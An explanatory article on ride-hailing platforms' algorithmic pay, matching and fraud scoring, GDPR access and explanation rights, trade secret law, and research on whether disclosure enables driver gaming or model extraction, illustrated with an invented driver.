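# Commercial confidentiality and the scrutiny of automated decision systems: ride-hailing platforms, drivers and auditors

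## What do platforms keep secret, and who asks to see it?

Ride-hailing platforms, such as the American company Uber and the Indian company Ola, run apps that connect passengers with drivers. Their software does much of what a dispatcher and a manager would do in a taxi firm. It chooses which driver gets a trip, sets the rider's price and the driver's pay, averages riders' ratings and checks for signs of fraud. It can also lead to deactivation, the temporary or permanent closure of a driver's account, which stops the driver's income from the platform.

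Drivers see little of how the software reaches the decisions that affect them. When they ask, the companies often decline to explain. One reason the companies give is that the software's workings are a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Much of the argument has taken place in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to see the data that organisations hold on them and, in some cases, to be told how software used those data. Uber runs its international business from Amsterdam, so drivers from other countries have gone to the Dutch courts, beginning with a group from Britain in 2020. In the newest case, from September 2026, a Dutch foundation called WIE International is suing over the software that sets pay and assigns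 trips. The claim concerns about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

### One trip, from request to fraud check

Take an invented driver, Samira, waiting in her car on a weekday evening. Her fares, ratings and scores below are made up for illustration.

In batched matching, the software holds a ride request for a moment and considers riders together, instead of sending each one the nearest car at once. For example, two riders, Tom and Lena, ask for cars a few seconds apart. One driver, Samira, is two minutes from Tom and four from Lena. Another, Piotr, is four minutes from Tom and nine from Lena. If the software sent Samira to Tom at once, Lena would wait nine minutes for Piotr, and the two waits would total eleven minutes. If it considers both riders together, it can send Piotr to Tom and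 Samira to Lena, so that each rider waits four minutes, for a total of eight. The waiting times come from *Matching riders with drivers*, Uber's public account of the method.

Samira sees an offer with a pickup four minutes away. She does not see Tom or Piotr, the calculation that sent her to the farther rider, or whether anything in her own record affected the match. Uber says it uses "many factors", including distance, vehicle type, traffic and airport queues, and adds that it may test features and pricing that its account leaves out. It does not name driver performance as a factor, but *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber’s algorithms know* (Meyer, 2020) reported that Uber's algorithms did use performance information to allocate rides.

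The app then quotes Lena €24 for a 10-kilometre journey that should take 20 minutes, and offers Samira €15.60 to drive it. Under a published tariff of, say, €1.20 a kilometre and 25 cents a minute, Samira would have earned €17, and she could have checked the figure herself. Uber separated the two prices in stages. At first, riders agreed to a fare calculated in advance while drivers still earned a rate per mile and minute, as a spokesman told Fortune (2016). Later Uber introduced upfront pricing for drivers too, fixing their pay in advance.

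Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists the factors that go into a driver's pay for a trip: its length and duration, where it starts and ends, surge pricing, traffic, how busy both areas are, the chance of another trip soon afterwards, and past demand and earnings by area. It doesn't give their weights. Before accepting, Samira sees her pay, the destination, and the time and distance to the pickup and the drop-off. This is a real gain, because most drivers used to learn such things only after accepting, as The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) noted. But drivers told The Markup that they could no longer predict their pay with a rough calculation, as they once had. Uber doesn't list Lena's €24 fare among the things Samira can see before accepting, so Samira cannot work out that the take rate, the share of the fare that the platform keeps,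 is 35%.

Drivers backing the 2026 claim say that the software has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber told reporters that it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour, or use a history of accepting or refusing trips to personalise pay. Samira's screen shows only her own offer, so she cannot tell whether Piotr would have got €17 for the same journey. Uber's denial also covers only pay, not how trips are allocated. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences or behaviour. Uber has also at times used drivers' behaviour to decide what they can see. In an undated notice to Californian drivers, *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, it limited advance sight of fare and destination to those who had accepted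 five of their last ten requests.

Roadworks delay Samira, and the trip takes 31 minutes. Lena gives her three stars and ticks a box for lateness. Suppose the app displays the average of the last 500 ratings, and Lena's rating replaces an old five-star one. The average falls from 4.820 to 4.816, so Samira still sees 4.82. The platform has a record of who gave the three stars and of the lateness complaint. According to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), the British union behind the 2020 complaint, Uber kept driver profiles with labels such as "late arrival/missed ETA" and "negative attitude", which drivers could not see.

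The last step is the fraud check. Uber adjusts an upfront fare when unexpected traffic lengthens a trip, so a dishonest driver has a reason to drive slowly. The software compares Samira's location trace with the forecast route, finds no roadworks on its map, and raises her fraud score from 0.52 to 0.71. The platform acts on scores above 0.70. Ola had a real score of this kind, a "fraud probability score", which drivers asked about in a case that appears in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Samira sees neither her score nor the threshold. If the platform closes her account, she may learn of it from a notice saying that she committed fraud, with no personal contact, as Uber drivers did in another case that WageIndicator summarises. She will not know whether a person read her file first, although much of the law depends on this.

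### Four things she could ask for

Suppose the platform does close Samira's account, and she writes to it. The smallest thing she can ask for is her own data: the location trace, the offers she received, the three-star rating, the note about lateness and the 0.71. She might find a plain mistake there, but she would not learn how the software used the data. For that she needs an explanation of the decision, for instance that the trip ran eleven minutes over the forecast, that it was her third such trip in a month, and that these two facts counted most.

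Aggregate records are figures about many drivers, such as the median take rate on evening trips or the number of accounts closed for fraud and later reopened. Samira would want them if she suspected that the software flagged drivers in her district more often than others, because her own file could not show this. But the law firm Clifford Chance observed in *UK-based Uber drivers launch Dutch court proceedings to obtain Uber's algorithm* (2020) that some platforms hold no data on their workers' race or gender, which leaves no way to detect indirect discrimination. The largest request is for the model or code itself: the program, its numerical weights and the threshold of 0.70.

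A good reason for withholding one of these may be a poor reason for withholding another. A rival could copy the pricing code, and a dishonest driver who knew the threshold could pad trips to just under it. Samira's location trace carries neither risk, since she could have recorded it on her own phone. The risk of giving an explanation depends on its detail. "Your trip ran eleven minutes over" reveals little, while a full list of signals with their weights comes close to revealing the model. Take rates by district would not help anyone fake a trip, but they would be useful to a competitor about to enter the city. Lena's privacy is irrelevant to the code, but it matters a good deal if Samira asks for every rating with its date and time, since she may remember who was in the car at 18:40 on Tuesday.

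If a platform refuses every request in a letter for a reason that applies to only one of them, the refusal is worth questioning. A demand for source code is also worth questioning when the person making it only needs to know why an account was closed.

### Who asks, and what for

Drivers ask for this information to check their pay, decide which trips are worth taking and contest deactivations. According to WageIndicator, the drivers who sued in 2020 wanted to know about batched matching, upfront pricing and how average ratings are calculated. Clifford Chance reports that they also wanted evidence that Uber is more than an intermediary and directs their work as an employer would. The complaint in the 2026 case is broader. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the published extract of its summons, WIE International argues that drivers do not know which data Uber uses,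 what it concludes about them or how those conclusions affect their pay and trips.

Unions want the same material in bulk. The ADCU planned a "data trust", a store of drivers' records outside the platforms' control, for use in collective bargaining. It also invites drivers to join one large request, explaining on its sign-up page that in its experience Uber "blocks and delays" individual requests and then sends incomplete data. Uber said in 2020 that its privacy team works hard to provide whatever data people are entitled to. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in a December 2023 decision, reproduced by privacy-web.nl (2023), that drivers had to go through too many steps in the app to reach the form for requesting their data; Uber replied that no rule fixes the permitted number. In *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter published by Privacy International, twelve organisations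 asked Uber and two food delivery companies for a public register of the algorithms that manage workers and for every algorithmic decision to come with the main reasons for it.

The law they all rely on protects any "data subject", meaning anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, not only drivers, and a ruling won by one kind of data subject helps the rest. The leading EU case on trade secrets and explanations began when a mobile phone operator in Austria turned down a customer after an automated credit check, as Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* recounts. The customer needed to know how the credit agency had reached its assessment. In an earlier Finnish case, which Meyer describes, an 83-year-old man could not find out why a lender had rejected him. The data protection authority found that the lender's system would not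 approve credit for anyone of his age.

Regulators may need internal records that drivers would never see to decide whether a company has broken the law. The resulting fines can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for what IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described as letting software fire drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

Researchers usually care about patterns across thousands of trips. According to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*, work by Oxford University and Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group leading the 2026 case, indicates that many drivers earn less per hour since Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Access to individual data can support such research, because enough personal files combined form aggregate records that the company never agreed to publish. WIE International, for example, obtained trip records through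 access requests and gave them to the economists at Oxera to estimate drivers' losses.

### The provisions behind the requests

Four parts of the GDPR are most relevant here. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, is the one that has to answer.

Under the right of access in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the controller must tell people whether it makes automated decisions about them, including by profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The controller must also, "at least in those cases", give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing means for the person and what consequences to expect, according to the text reproduced in deceptive.design's *GDPR Article 15*. This is the right to an explanation, but the text does not settle how much detail is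 meaningful, or whether the information should be about the individual or the system in general.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 still requires the controller to let the person reach a human being, put their side and contest the decision (*Automated individual decision-making*).

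Because the two articles are linked, platforms have a defence that doesn't rely on secrecy. If a member of staff was meaningfully involved in closing Samira's account, the platform can argue that there was no automated decision and that it doesn't have to explain the logic to her. It can also argue that a single offer of €15.60 is too minor to count as significant. Clifford Chance thought in 2020 that the drivers would probably be able to show a significant effect, since the algorithms in effect determine whether a driver gets a ride, and so what the driver can earn.

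Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, the right to obtain a copy of one's data must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Trade secrets may count among those rights, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Europe's Highest Court Compels Disclosure of Automated Decision-Making Procedures and Principles*. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, guide its interpretation but are not binding on their own. Recital 63 lists trade secrets and the copyright in software as interests to protect, but adds that the result "should not be a refusal to provide all information" (reprinted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*). A company may therefore withhold some information on these grounds, but not all of it.

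These provisions could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. According to Mondaq's *Digital Package on Simplification*, another proposal would let controllers charge for or reject requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This could affect drivers who want their records for a dispute over pay or employment status, because the right does not currently depend on the purpose of the request. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October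 2026, and Tomas Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expected Parliament to agree its own in February 2027. The two sides will negotiate after that, so the existing text still applies in December 2026.

### The grounds for refusal

Platforms' usual reasons for refusing disclosure include trade secrecy and the prevention of cheating. They argue that they have spent money on their matching, pricing or fraud software, and that competitors would gain from seeing how it works. They also argue that people who know what a fraud system looks for can avoid setting it off. Uber and Ola gave both reasons in Amsterdam when they withheld information about their fraud detection, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer.

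The third is other people's privacy. A driver's file also contains riders' ratings, complaints and pickup addresses, and an explanation that compares one person with others may reveal information about the others. The Austrian credit case raised both this point and the first, and the heading of the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) lists "Personal data of third parties" directly after "Trade secret".

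## When does a pricing or rating system count as a trade secret?

Trade secrecy has a legal definition, so a judge can check whether a platform's claim meets it. EU countries take the definition from *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, which they had to write into national law by June 2018. The Dutch statute uses an identical definition.

### The three-part test

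Information has to pass every part of the test. It must be secret, meaning that it is not "generally known among or readily accessible to" people who normally deal with information of that kind. For fare software, those people are the engineers and managers of other platforms. A pricing rule they all know is therefore not secret, even if no driver knows it. A platform can show its code to a contractor who has signed a confidentiality agreement without losing secrecy. A combination of ordinary facts can also be secret if outsiders don't know exactly how it fits together. For example, a rival may not know how much Uber's formula adds for rain, even though every platform knows that rain raises demand.

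The information must also have commercial value "because it is secret". Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) discuss this requirement in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion on access requests and trade secrets. The three University of Amsterdam researchers wrote it unpaid for an appeal in which the social network X was resisting a user's request for its records on him. They read "because" to mean that the information's usefulness to its holder is not enough. A unique internal database that could train an AI model has some value because others lack it. A platform's list of drivers who have changed their bank details is useful to the platform every week, but no rival would want it.

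Under the Directive, a trade secret's commercial value must come from its being secret, but one recital makes this less clear. It gives, as an example of commercial value, information whose unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. Suppose a platform's records showed that it had closed hundreds of accounts by mistake. Publishing them would hurt the business, but a competitor would learn nothing it could use in its own service. Irion and colleagues hold that the recital doesn't change the requirement. The binding text supports them, and on that reading information isn't a trade secret merely because its disclosure would embarrass the company.

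Finally, the holder must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, such as using passwords, restricting access and requiring confidentiality agreements. Aplin, Radauer and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of EU Trade Secrets Law in the Data Economy*, describe a large manufacturer that, after the Directive came in, trained its staff to sort information into public, internal and confidential. A figure shown on every driver's screen would not meet this requirement.

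American federal law applies nearly the same tests. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be a formula, method, program or code, among much else. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have "independent economic value" because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, splits this into three elements much like the European ones. US law heavily influenced other countries' rules, according to Hrdy's *Independent Economic Value* (2023). The world trade agreement TRIPS contains the same phrase about value as the Directive.

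*Court Evaluates Evidence of a Trade Secret's Independent Economic Value* (Hecht, Brooke and Moran, 2023) reports that in *Synopsys v. Risk Based Security*, a US federal appeals court would not infer an alleged secret's value from a company's revenue and acquisition price without evidence connecting those sums to the secret itself. By the same reasoning, Uber's turnover alone would not prove that its fraud formula is valuable.

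### What the Directive forbids

The Directive makes certain ways of getting, using and disclosing a trade secret unlawful, such as copying files without authorisation or breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't give anyone ownership of the information. People who receive the secret from a wrongdoer are also liable if they knew, or ought to have known, where it came from. It is lawful for a rival to work out the same pricing formula independently. It is also lawful for someone to learn the formula by studying a product they lawfully have, unless a valid contract forbids such study.

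Under Article 3(2), acquiring or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Other provisions protect whistleblowers who act in the general public interest, and workers who pass a secret to representatives who need it to do their job. According to a recital, the Directive should not affect people's right of access to their personal data.

The Directive gives a platform a claim against an engineer who takes the code to a competitor, but it does not by itself entitle the platform to refuse an access request from Samira, the invented driver whose account it closed after a delayed trip. Trade secrets limit her request only through the GDPR's protection of the rights of others. Irion and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right of access can itself provide legal permission to see a trade secret, once a court has weighed the interests. They infer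 from the Court of Justice's ruling in the Austrian credit case that the judge first examines the material, then applies the definition of a trade secret, and weighs secrecy against access only if the material meets that definition. Even when it does, a recital allows the law to require whoever receives the secret to keep it confidential.

### Applying the test to Samira's case

The platform's strongest trade secret claim is to its source code. Rivals have never seen the code and could save months of work with it, and the platform presumably restricts who can open it. Parts taken from public software libraries are not secret, although the way the platform has assembled them may be. The platform's claim to old code may be weaker. Hrdy and Lemley (2021) argue that courts should borrow from trademark law, where an owner who stops using a mark for long enough must prove an intention to resume.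 Under this approach, if the platform replaced its fraud software after closing Samira's account, it might lose protection for the old version. It could reply that rivals could still learn from the old code how the new code works.

The weights are the numbers that set how much each signal counts. Suppose a trip that runs far over its forecast time adds 0.12 to a driver's fraud score, and a third such trip in a month adds another 0.07. Together they raised Samira's score from 0.52 to 0.71. A competitor can't see these figures and would need data from many trips and confirmed frauds to estimate its own, so their value does come from secrecy. They may be worth more than the code around them, which any competent team could write.

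A plain list of factors has a much weaker claim to secrecy. Uber publishes the factors behind its upfront pay, so that list is not secret. Rivals would already have guessed most of an unpublished list such as "distance, traffic, time of day". A signal that nobody else had thought of using would be an exception. Irion and colleagues similarly note that it surprises nobody that X's filters react to a term for child abuse material. They add that a company can't claim secrecy for information that another law obliges it to publish, even if it hasn't complied.

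An explanation of a decision falls between the list and the weights. Irion and colleagues maintain that describing how an algorithm works does not in principle disclose the secret in it. They cite Advocate General Richard de la Tour, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who thought that the right of access would rarely expose a trade secret because it doesn't extend to technical material. That seems right for an explanation such as "your trip ran eleven minutes over". But he points out in the same opinion that the Directive protects the meaning of information rather than the characters that record it. A description therefore keeps the secret only if it leaves out the weights. Telling Samira that a third late trip adds 0.07 discloses the weight as completely as the line of code would.

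Samira's own score, 0.71, is unlikely to qualify, because a rival could do almost nothing with it and the Directive excludes trivial information. The scores of every driver in a city could qualify, since a competitor could use them to recruit the most reliable drivers. The platform might object that someone with enough scores, matched to enough trips, could work out the weights. That doesn't make a single score a trade secret, though it is a reason to worry about releasing scores in bulk or to people who want to cheat.

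The last item is a log of what the platform did to her account: 19:11 trip ended, 19:12 route mismatch, 19:12 score raised, 19:30 account closed. X's log was also a chronological record of actions taken on one user's account. Irion and colleagues thought it unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, because dates and times are everyday information and no other company would gain an advantage from a record of one person's account. In their view, X's effort to create the log and keep it private made no difference. They also stressed that the log recorded the results of moderation, not the reasoning behind them.

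They acknowledged that they hadn't seen the log, and their opinion supported the user's side. An entry reading "route mismatch" reveals very little, whereas one that gave the name, version and threshold of the triggered rule would reveal more. A judge would need to go through the entries and might find one or two worth blacking out in an otherwise harmless document.

### A test on real ride-hailing records

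A US court has applied the definition to the aggregate records of Uber and Lyft. The two companies had to send the city of Seattle quarterly reports that included the share of rides that began in each postal district. Researchers use such figures to look for redlining, the practice of giving worse service to districts where many people of colour live. Jeff Kirk, a Texas resident, asked the city for the reports.

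In *Lyft, Inc. v. City of Seattle*, Justice Stephens (2018) wrote for the majority of the Washington Supreme Court, which accepted that the reports were probably trade secrets but called it a close question. The reports showed where each company made its money and where it might launch shared rides or subscriptions. The trial judge had found that each company wanted the other's reports, a finding Stephens considered "hotly debatable". When asked what Lyft would pay for Uber's figures, a witness said they would be "worth every penny" but gave no number.

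The city argued that the information couldn't be secret because drivers, some of whom worked for both companies, saw it every day. Stephens replied that each driver knows only his or her own trips, which are not the data the companies protect. This reply supports a platform's case for keeping citywide patterns from a competitor, but not for withholding a driver's own trip data from her, as a platform might do with Samira.

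### The argument from innovation

The Directive's recitals set out the case for protection, and platforms make a serious version of it. A platform might spend €5 million on trials in thirty cities and learn that riders will tolerate a four-minute wait but start to cancel at six. If rivals can see the resulting setting and copy it within a week, the platform earns no more than companies that paid nothing for the trials, and it may not run them next time. Riders and drivers would then lose the shorter waits that the trials might have produced.

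Disclosure also can't be undone. A recital warns that losing a secret can have "devastating effects", because the holder can never return to the position before publication. A court that wrongly protects a secret can still order its release later. But this argument overlooks the harm that delay can cause drivers, who can't recover the work they lose if their accounts stay closed for a year during litigation.

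The companies can also argue that other kinds of protection suit this software badly. Appleyard Lees' *Trade secrets*, an article by a law firm that advises on such protection, points out that patents often can't cover algorithms and datasets. A patent also requires the inventor to publish the invention. Copyright protects a program's code but not the idea behind it, so a rival could write its own code for the same pricing method. The EU's database right rewards investment in collecting data rather than generating them, and Aplin and colleagues say the two are hard to tell apart for data from connected devices. The article *Trade secrecy in automated decisions* opposes pushing companies towards patents as the cure for opacity. It argues that the law can protect secrecy and still compel disclosure when the public interest is strong enough.

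There is limited evidence that the law has the promised effect of making firms more willing to share valuable data. Aplin and colleagues collected 84 survey responses and held 51 interviews on this question, and found it difficult to conclude that trade secret protection had this effect. Most firms relied on contracts and treated trade secret law as a backup. The study concentrated on sectors such as cars, pharmaceuticals, energy and finance, and nearly half the survey responses came from German-speaking countries, so it is only a rough guide to ride-hailing. Article 18 of the Directive (European Union, *Sanctions, reporting and final provisions*) required the European Commission to evaluate the law by 9 June 2026. In August 2026, Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* described the first full evaluation as still to come.

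### Claims that nobody tests

Many critics accept the innovation argument but object to how easily a company can invoke it. A patent office examines an invention before granting rights in it, but no office examines or registers trade secrets. A company acquires one by meeting the legal definition, and it can claim to have done so at any time. Aplin and colleagues found that firms often claimed trade secret protection even though they were unsure what qualified. They explain that this carries little risk, because only litigation fully tests the claim.

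When a company refuses an access request by claiming a trade secret, the person who made the request has to pay to challenge the claim in court. Irion and colleagues, drawing on earlier scholarship, say that regulators in particular tend to presume that a trade secret exists and go straight to protecting it. They also report that courts in EU countries have rarely accepted trade secrets as a valid reason to limit access requests. If so, a refusal may succeed mainly against people who can't afford to challenge it.

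American scholars have found a similar habit among judges, who assume that a company wouldn't guard information or sue over it unless it were valuable. Hrdy (2022), in *The Value in Secrecy*, argues that this is wrong, because a company's best-kept secret may be worthless compared with what the rest of the industry already knows, and companies have other reasons to sue. She groups the ways a secrecy claim can fail under four headings: amount, causation, type and timing. A claim over Samira's log would fail on causation, since the log's usefulness to the platform doesn't depend on rivals' ignorance of it.

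Development costs cause a related confusion. Companies like to cite them, and the Seattle ruling repeated a rule from Washington case law that effort and expense in developing information give it independent economic value. Dickinson (2026), in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, objects to such evidence and argues that the test should be whether competitors' ignorance gives the holder an economic advantage. A platform might spend millions on a rating system that works no better than its rivals', and the rivals would then gain nothing by learning its details. A cheap accidental discovery can also be worth a great deal. Costs matter to the argument about incentives, but they are poor proof that a particular document is a trade secret.

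Graves (2025), a practising lawyer and teacher, thinks that courts neglect another part of the American test, which is whether others could readily discover the information. He suspects that litigants invent some alleged secrets for the lawsuit. That part of the test matters for ride-hailing because a competitor can easily find individual fares by requesting quotes in the app, though the formula behind them may not be easy to discover.

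Courts may be getting stricter about whether a claimed trade secret has value. *For What It's Worth* (2023), a client note from the law firm McGuireWoods, quotes Hrdy and Lemley's complaint that courts had in effect ignored the statute's value requirement, but warns companies that courts have recently expected them to prove that value.

### Other kinds of confidentiality

A company may have good reason to call information confidential even when it isn't a trade secret. "Confidential" can refer to several duties, which don't all bind the same people.

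A contractual duty of confidence comes from an agreement. Uber could pay a consultant to write a report and forbid the consultant to show it to anyone, even if it contained nothing of commercial value. The consultant would breach the contract by leaking it, but the Directive's remedies would not apply, because they cover only trade secrets. A contract also binds only the people who made it. If the platform has promised a software supplier never to explain a fraud tool, that promise doesn't bind Samira, and her rights under the GDPR don't depend on it.

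Public records law has its own category, often called confidential business information, for documents that a company has given to a government and that a member of the public then asks to see. The US Supreme Court considered the federal version in 2019, in a case about grocery shops' income from food benefits. According to the US Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The ruling overturned more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Because the standard doesn't require the information's value to come from secrecy, a document could meet it and still fail the trade secret test.

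Washington State's law works quite differently, and the Seattle companies lost in court there even though they had probably shown a trade secret. KUOW's *WA court slams down Uber and Lyft 'trade secrets'... for now* reported a five-to-four ruling that trade secrets have no automatic exemption from the state's public records law. To block release, the companies would have to prove that disclosure was clearly not in the public interest and would cause substantial and irreparable damage. They also could not rely on the city's assurances, since a city cannot promise more confidentiality than the law allows. The judges sent the case back for a lower court to apply that standard, and an Uber spokesman told Government Technology that the company would keep fighting the release.

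Other people's privacy, unlike trade secrecy, doesn't depend on commercial value. Lena, the rider who complained that Samira was late, has an interest in staying anonymous whether or not the platform would gain from secrecy. The platform can't waive that interest for her by deciding that her complaint is worthless to competitors.

Only details that would identify Lena need protection. Irion and colleagues describe a 2023 judgment, known as *Pankki*, in which the Court of Justice treated log files as part of the right of access but required a balance where the files identified the company's employees. A platform could likewise tell Samira that a rider had complained of lateness, but leave out the exact time and Lena's wording.

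## Would disclosure let drivers cheat or competitors copy the system?

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that explaining its fraud checks would help cheats and competitors, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Researchers have studied both predictions, mostly outside ride-hailing.

### When people game a published rule

Research on gaming starts from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). Its opening example is a school that has found that children from homes with many books do better. If the school selects pupils on that basis, parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books. In the paper's model, one side publishes a rule for sorting people. Each person then changes what the rule measures, but only if the better result is worth more than the money or effort the change takes.

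The school can allow for this by setting a higher bar. Suppose it wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 100 books to any family. If the school sets the bar at 150, only families that already own more than 50 will find it worth buying the rest. The published rule then selects the children the school wants, although a family with 60 books has to buy 90 more to get in.

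Suppose that Samira's platform publishes its fraud formula, including the threshold of 0.70. Another invented driver, Viktor, gets a friend to book trips that never take place, and they make €8 in bonuses on each. A fake trip scores 0.80, with 0.30 for the friend's new account and 0.50 for a phone that doesn't move. Viktor reads the formula and looks for the cheapest way to get below 0.70. Borrowing an older rider account costs him €1 a trip and lowers the score to 0.50. That leaves €7 a trip, and the platform no longer catches him.

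The platform could raise the weight for a stationary phone to 0.75, so that an older account is no longer enough. If an app that sends false GPS coordinates costs 50 cents a trip, Viktor will buy it and carry on. But if the platform checks the coordinates against toll-gate records, which he can't fake, he will have to drive the whole route. He will then stop, even though he knows the formula, because he would spend €9 in fuel and time to collect €8.

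Publishing the rule could also have helped Samira. If she had known that a third long delay in a month would raise her score, she could have avoided the roadworks or reported them at once. Taking the quicker route would have kept her within the rule, and it is also what the platform wants. To deter other drivers from padding trips to just under the limit, the platform can pay nothing extra for short delays.

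Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to malicious software defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier took into account how difficult or self-defeating each change would be. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates of that difficulty were rough.

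They wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results, but they accepted that it might sometimes be necessary. They had already shown that finding a nearly optimal gaming-proof rule can be computationally intractable when the costs of changing follow no convenient pattern. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) further supports their caution by proving, on a standard assumption, that no efficient general method finds even a locally best rule. Because these are worst-case results, they don't show that any particular fraud check needs secrecy, but they do mean that a platform can't count on a ready-made method for doing without it.

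### What drivers have done without seeing the rules

The best-documented tactic is the coordinated log-off. Drivers switch off their apps together, the software detects a shortage and raises the price, and the drivers come back online to earn the higher fares. IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy* reported that researchers at Warwick Business School and New York University interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and analysed more than 1,000 forum posts. One London driver urged others to stay offline until the surge and, when someone asked why, replied, "Less supply high demand = surge." The University of Warwick said the study also found that drivers tricked the software so they could cancel unwanted fares and avoid UberPOOL, Uber's shared rides.

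At Reagan National Airport, near Washington, drivers did this several times a night for a minute or two at a time, according to an account quoted in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022). *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) examined how widespread such behaviour was, using about 28 million Uber price estimates recorded over nearly four weeks in 2019 for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan, the evening surges did not follow the passenger capacity of arriving planes, which suggests that demand wasn't causing them. The researchers identified six other places with similar patterns: Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two in New York. They thought artificial surges were likely there but had no records of drivers' movements to prove it. Routes in Brussels and Johannesburg showed no significant surges.

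Their model of two drivers helps explain the difference. Neither driver risks much by waiting offline when there are almost enough customers for both, but when there is barely more than one customer, a driver who logs off may get nothing while the other takes the fare. Whether drivers log off therefore depends on local demand and on whether they trust one another.

Other tactics are plainly fraudulent. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection in Ride Hailing Platforms* (2025) describes drivers who collect payment for trips that never happened, and others, notably in Sri Lanka, who agree a lower fare with the passenger, mark the trip as complete and continue off the app to avoid commission. Drivers can also fake their location, for example to join an airport queue from home. Outsiders would find the scale of this much harder to judge, because false coordinates don't show up clearly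 in public prices.

Drivers developed the log-offs while Uber kept its formula secret. They only needed to know that scarcity raises prices, and any platform with surge pricing has to tell its drivers that if it wants them to respond. So secrecy doesn't prevent gaming. A platform can fairly answer that disclosure might still make gaming worse, since drivers could use the exact formula to work out how many of them must log off and for how long.

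Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated what happens when drivers learn the platform's rules. They modelled 500 drivers in Manhattan, each represented by an AI agent trying to maximise its own income. In some runs, they gave the agents a plain-language account of how the platform sets fares, assigns trips and pays idle drivers to move to busier areas. The account was as detailed as the EU's new law on platform work requires. It gave the main factors and their relative importance, but no formulas or numbers.

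The informed agents cooperated more, and the share of relocation offers they declined fell from about 80% to 25%. The platform's profit fell by 3.7% under a policy that sent drivers wherever the platform had just lost requests, but hardly changed under one that relied on forecasts. Profit fell because the platform was now paying for moves it had been getting free, not because agents cheated. Uninformed agents had often refused the paid offer and then driven to the same area anyway.

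This is encouraging for disclosure at that level of detail, but it doesn't settle the argument about fraud, because the simulation had no fraud checks to evade. Its agents also couldn't log off and had no memory, so they could hardly have organised the tactic seen at Reagan.

### How to copy a model by asking it questions

Competitors might use disclosure to rebuild a model without seeing its code, a technique called model extraction. Suppose someone could submit made-up driver records to Samira's platform and see the exact scores. An ordinary record scores 0.52. The same record with one long delay scores 0.64, or 0.71 if that delay is the third in a month. The differences between successive scores, 0.12 and 0.07, are the weights of the two signals. If the formula is a weighted sum of 50 signals, 51 well-chosen records are enough to work out the whole formula.

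Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this kind of equation-solving in 2016. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts that many commercial prediction services were vulnerable to it because they returned precise confidence values with their answers. In 2019 Milli and colleagues showed that some explanations make copying a model even easier. They used gradients, which measure how much the result changes when each input changes slightly. In a model that adds up weighted signals, the gradients are the weights.

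Much of the recent work concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single exact counterfactual can reveal an entire linear model, which adds up weighted signals. If the change is measured by straight-line distance, the shortest line to the boundary between approval and refusal meets it at a right angle. The line's direction gives the relative size of every weight, and its end point shows where the boundary lies. Under some other measures of the change, an attacker needs one more answer than there are signals.

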